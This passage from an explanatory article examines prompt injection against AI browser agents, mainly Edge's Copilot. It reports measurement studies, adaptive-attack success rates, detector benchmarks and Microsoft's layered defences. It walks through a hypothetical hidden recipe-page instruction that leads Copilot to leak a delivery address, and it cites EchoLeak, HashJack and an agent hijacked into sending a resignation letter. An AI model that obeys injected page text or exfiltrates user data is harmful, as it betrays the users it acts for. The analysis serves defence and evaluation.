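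About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in its code. Most were not meant to steal from users. The largest group, 8,469 injections, was meant to make AI systems produce garbage. Another 4,093 told them not to reuse personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, and most of those targeted the AI system's own hidden instructions. Site operators had placed 78.4% of all the injections, while 1.4% came from visitors' comments and similar posts. Attacks like Brave's Reddit demonstration were evidently rare on the public web at that time.

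The search would have missed unfamiliar wordings, most pages behind a login, and sites that show the injection only to AI agents. The problem may also have grown since then. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

In a test of whether the injections worked, 13 models summarised pages containing 100 of them. Small models followed the injected instructions in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Closed commercial models did so in 0.6% of runs overall. The models could only write summaries, so the experiment doesn't show what a full browser agent would have done.

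Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Perplexity, tested agents on 32,187 cases built from injections in pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. The researchers then had software revise each failed injection based on how the agent had responded. This raised the average success rate to 78.79%, and the rate against the most vulnerable agent reached 95.41%.

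The low rates on real websites are therefore due more to attackers' lack of effort than to the agents' strength. A failure rate of a few percent may still be too high for an agent that reads strangers' pages all day. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable when an agent has access to email, banking or company systems.

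## How does Microsoft protect Edge, and how far do the protections go?

Microsoft assumes that Copilot will sometimes read text an attacker wrote, so its plan, published on 23 October 2025, the day the Copilot Actions preview opened, has three layers. First, Edge screens what Copilot reads. Second, it checks for task drift, which occurs when the agent departs from the user's request after reading outside content. Third, it restricts what Copilot can do, in case the first two layers fail. Two of the techniques, Spotlighting and Task Tracker, were still in testing that day.

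| Layer | Live in October 2025 | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| Screening what Copilot reads | Allow list, SmartScreen, Prompt Shields, safety training | Spotlighting |
| Detecting task drift | Relevance checks, pauses on sensitive sites | Task Tracker |
| Limiting the damage | No saved passwords or form data, no downloads, no browser settings, no other apps | None |

### The protections that were live

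The allow list names the sites where Copilot may act without asking first, but how much the list matters depends on a setting. Under Balanced, which Microsoft recommends, Copilot works freely on popular, commonly trusted sites and asks before using others. Under Strict, it asks every time. Under Light, which Microsoft labels "least secure", it can act on most sites without asking. The October post described only Balanced and Strict.

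SmartScreen, Edge's existing filter against scams, phishing and malware, also applies to the agent, and Copilot can't click past its warning page. Microsoft says it can block a newly confirmed scam site for all Edge users within minutes, and add a site that is unsafe for Copilot to a separate blocklist within hours. These measures help only after somebody has noticed the attack.

On the sites that remain, a classifier called Prompt Shields checks the content for malicious instructions. Microsoft has also trained Copilot to report content that encourages violence or other harmful behaviour, but a politely worded injection requesting a delivery address may not encourage anything of that kind.

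The drift checks use a second model to judge whether a site is relevant to the task. If it has little to do with the task, Copilot pauses and lets the user decide. Copilot also asks for permission when it reaches something sensitive, such as email, banking or health. Microsoft's illustration of a relevance check shows Copilot pausing over Wikipedia. Because people routinely look things up there, the check may often interrupt users unnecessarily, although the pause may be justified because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

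While Copilot is in control, Edge withholds saved passwords and form data, blocks downloads, and keeps the agent away from settings pages, the file picker and other programs. It also prevents Copilot from granting a site access to the camera. Because the browser enforces these limits, they should hold even if text on a page misleads Copilot. *Building Browser Agents*, a paper by the founder of a company that makes such an agent, argues that safety boundaries should be enforced in code rather than left to a model's judgement.

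In July 2025, Microsoft promised that Copilot Mode would have access to credentials, but it later blocked access to passwords. By October, it reasoned that limiting the data a model can reach reduces the harm the model can do.

### Spotlighting and Task Tracker

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposed altering untrusted text to make its source easier for the model to identify. A developer can put markers around the text, insert a marker throughout it, or encode it. For example, replacing each space with a marker turns "add two eggs" into "add^two^eggs". The developer then tells the model not to obey any instructions in the altered text.

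Spotlighting is easy to apply to text, where it can replace the spaces between words. But Copilot works at least partly from screenshots, which have no space characters to replace, and Microsoft's post doesn't explain how Spotlighting would apply to them.

Task Tracker, described in *Get my drift?* (2024), examines the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. It records them once after the model has read only the user's request and again after the model has also read the outside text. A small classifier then examines the difference. If the text is a clean recipe, the difference should reflect ingredients and quantities, while an injected instruction should leave signs of a second task. Task Tracker can therefore raise an alarm before the agent has clicked on anything, but it requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of commercial models don't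 have.

Microsoft said it would report how both techniques performed in Edge. Its help page for Browse with Copilot includes neither, but it also omits Prompt Shields, so the page is little evidence of whether the two techniques are still being tested.

The most relevant public test used email instead of a browser. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several people at Microsoft, describes a contest in which 839 people tried to take over a simulated email assistant. Contestants wrote an email that the assistant would read while it summarised an inbox or answered a question. They succeeded if the assistant then sent a specified message to an address the organisers had chosen. Depending on the level, the assistant's defence was Spotlighting, Prompt Shields, Task Tracker, a language model acting as a judge, or all four together. Contestants knew which defence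 they faced and were not penalised for failing.

Attackers made 461,640 attempts. About 29,000 distinct emails got the assistant to send the message, and about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences. Combining defences reduced success significantly. The emails that detectors caught had worked on the assistant much more often than those the detectors missed, so disguising an instruction from a detector probably also makes it less effective on the assistant. These results are the best evidence for Microsoft's layered approach.

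Prompt Shields looks weaker. Classifiers of its type, which assess only the text, caught only 60% to 68% of attacks because many of the emails read like normal office requests. The language model acting as a judge caught 99.4%.

Spotlighting works well mainly against attackers who don't adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a benchmark's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and a similar defence, but software that searched for better wording succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap across seven defences, including Spotlighting, on a small model. The strongest fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive ones 41.8%.

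### How well detectors do on web pages

Chen and colleagues published newer figures for web pages in October 2026. They tested 16 models and two small detectors of their own, called BrowseSafe-Guard, but did not test Prompt Shields. Half of the test pages contained an injection. The table shows some of the results. The share of injections caught is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

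| Detector | Form of the page | Injections caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | About 98% | 1.35% |
| GPT-5.5 | HTML | About 98% | 20.99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | About 97% | 14.32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | About 80% | 4.03% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | About 93% | 6.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Screenshot | About 83% | 28.08% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Screenshot | About 25% | 6.72% |

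The general models either raised many false alarms or missed many of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard did better and cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, against at least $18.95 for the frontier models. But it was trained on other pages from the same collection, so it may do less well on pages from other sources.

False alarms are a bigger problem than they look in the table, because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues searched an October 2025 crawl and found injections on about eight pages in a million. At that rate, even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.35% would flag some 13,500 clean pages for every eight injected ones. The real ratio is probably lower, because the search missed some injections and the benchmark's clean pages may look more suspicious than most, since they are copies of attacked pages with the injection removed. Still, a browser that stopped at every alarm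 would be unusable, and Microsoft listed reducing false positives as part of its remaining work on Task Tracker.

In 74.15% of the cases where a model in the benchmark followed an injection, the model flagged the same page as an attack in a separate test. Microsoft's design uses a separate classifier and a second model for some of the checking, so it doesn't rely on the agent to check itself.

The choice of agent model also matters. After software had adapted the attacks, those meant to change more than the agent's answer succeeded on 7.90% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 91.41% against Kimi K2.

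### The recipe page again

Suppose a user on the Balanced setting asks Copilot to order the ingredients from the recipe page with the hidden passage. If the page belongs to a large cooking site, the site is probably on the allow list, so Copilot can proceed without asking. If it is a small blog, Copilot asks for permission, and the user, who chose the recipe, says yes. Nothing about either site would trigger SmartScreen. Prompt Shields might well catch a crude order to ignore the user, but a passage that reads like a note about delivery is more likely to get through.

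Edge is most likely to stop the attack when Copilot tries to open the second site. An obscure address isn't on the allow list and has nothing to do with flour, so Edge should prompt the user at least once. If the passage sends Copilot to the user's email, Edge should pause as it does for other sensitive sites.

An attacker could choose a site that fits the user's task. The passage might direct Copilot to a well-known supermarket's site where the user has an account, then have it copy the delivery address into a comment under the recipe. Both sites are related to the task and could be on the allow list. The password block makes no difference if the user is already signed in. The remaining protections are Prompt Shields and any pause Edge imposes before Copilot posts the comment. Posting may count as an action that needs the user's attention, but Microsoft doesn't list it as one.

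SOPGuard, an experimental defence for BrowserOS, would have asked the user at that point, because the address came from one site and the comment box belonged to another. Microsoft doesn't describe any such check for Edge's consumer agent.

### Where the protections are thin

An allow list covers whole websites, but an attacker needs only a few lines on an approved site to inject instructions. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *IPI-proxy* that attackers can use any comment field, wiki page or third-party widget they can write to on such a site. The paper also cites EchoLeak, an exploit in which one crafted email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak company data without the user clicking on anything. HashJack didn't require write access to the site, because it hid the instructions in the link to a genuine page.

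Withholding passwords gives some protection, because an attacker who gets a password can use it again later. But it doesn't protect accounts that are already open in the browser.

The prompts depend on the user's attention and give the user little information. The relevance check in Microsoft's illustration names the site and lets the user continue or cancel. It doesn't show the text that led Copilot there, so a user who thinks Copilot has a good reason will probably let it continue. Prompts are also annoying, as Consumer Reports' reviewer found.

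Users can stop Edge's permission requests for one site by choosing "Always allow", or for most sites by choosing the Light setting. Microsoft warns that Light increases the risk of malicious activity and advises using "Always allow" only on trusted sites. Microsoft doesn't say that Light removes the pauses before Copilot makes a purchase or sends an email, so those may remain.

### Controls for employers

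Businesses get stricter versions of the same protections. Under the plan Microsoft announced in November 2025, administrators had to turn on Copilot Mode, turn on its agent separately and list the sites where the agent could work. Unlike a home user, an employee therefore can't approve a new site for the agent. Microsoft advised starting with a short list of sites. Since May 2026, the agent has had its own policy.

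Edge also applies an employer's data-loss rules through Purview, Microsoft's data protection system. Microsoft says a rule that stops employees from copying sensitive data still applies while Copilot browses. Multi-tab reasoning leaves out content that the rules mark as sensitive. Protected Clipboard lets a company stop people from pasting data from its own web apps anywhere else.

That boundary resembles the one SOPGuard draws between websites, except that the company chooses where to draw it. Microsoft describes it as a limit on copying and pasting, but a browser agent can also read a figure on one page and type it into another. Whether the rules catch that matters for any company whose approved list includes both a confidential system and a page that outsiders can write on. Webmail is both confidential and open to outsiders' messages, as EchoLeak showed.

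Employers may also struggle to work out afterwards what an agent did. After Ignite 2026, Microsoft still described making browser agents visible in its identity and management tools as a "vision".

### Should people use these browsers yet?

Microsoft said it released the agent because it couldn't make agentic browsing safe on its own. It wanted a small group of engaged users and researchers with "a clear understanding of the possibilities and the potential risks" to try an opt-in preview while it tested further protections. Attackers adapt, so a defence tested only by its designers is hard to trust. But this argument fits a research preview better than a Microsoft 365 Premium benefit, which the agent became in May 2026, because people can subscribe without a clear understanding of prompt injection.

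OpenAI, which has its own browser agent to sell, wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained an AI attacker to find weaknesses in Atlas. In one of its attacks, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in the inbox caused the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and concluded that it could keep reducing the risk, though the risk would probably persist, as online scams do. It advised users to give the agent narrow tasks and to stay signed out where they could.

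The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reached a similar conclusion two weeks earlier. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by making the database treat typed input only as data. Language models have no equivalent protection, and David C thinks they may never have one. He credits marking techniques such as Microsoft's with making prompt injection harder, but wants designers to rely more on fixed limits that don't involve a model. He writes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

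By that standard, the password and download blocks are the soundest part of Edge's design. David C also recommends that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, a rule Edge doesn't follow. Under that rule, Copilot would lose access to the user's supermarket account after reading a stranger's recipe, which would make it much safer but unable to order the ingredients.

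Gartner, a research firm that advises businesses, went further in December 2025 and told security chiefs to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. It expected that even understanding the risks would take "years, not months", according to Thurrott's *Gartner*. Gartner seemed to have products like Comet and Atlas in mind, but Thurrott noted that Edge also met its definition of an AI browser because it has an AI sidebar and an agent. Besides prompt injection, Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* listed Gartner's fears that agents would book the wrong flights and that employees would have agents take the company's cybersecurity training for them.

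Critics thought a ban on AI browsers wouldn't last. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that companies should assess the AI service behind each browser instead. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called Gartner's advice futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. Gartner doesn't appear to have revised the advice since.

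An employer can keep Edge and still follow Gartner's advice on agents, because the agent stays off until an administrator enables it. Home subscribers decide for themselves, in a consent dialog that appears the first time they use Browse with Copilot.
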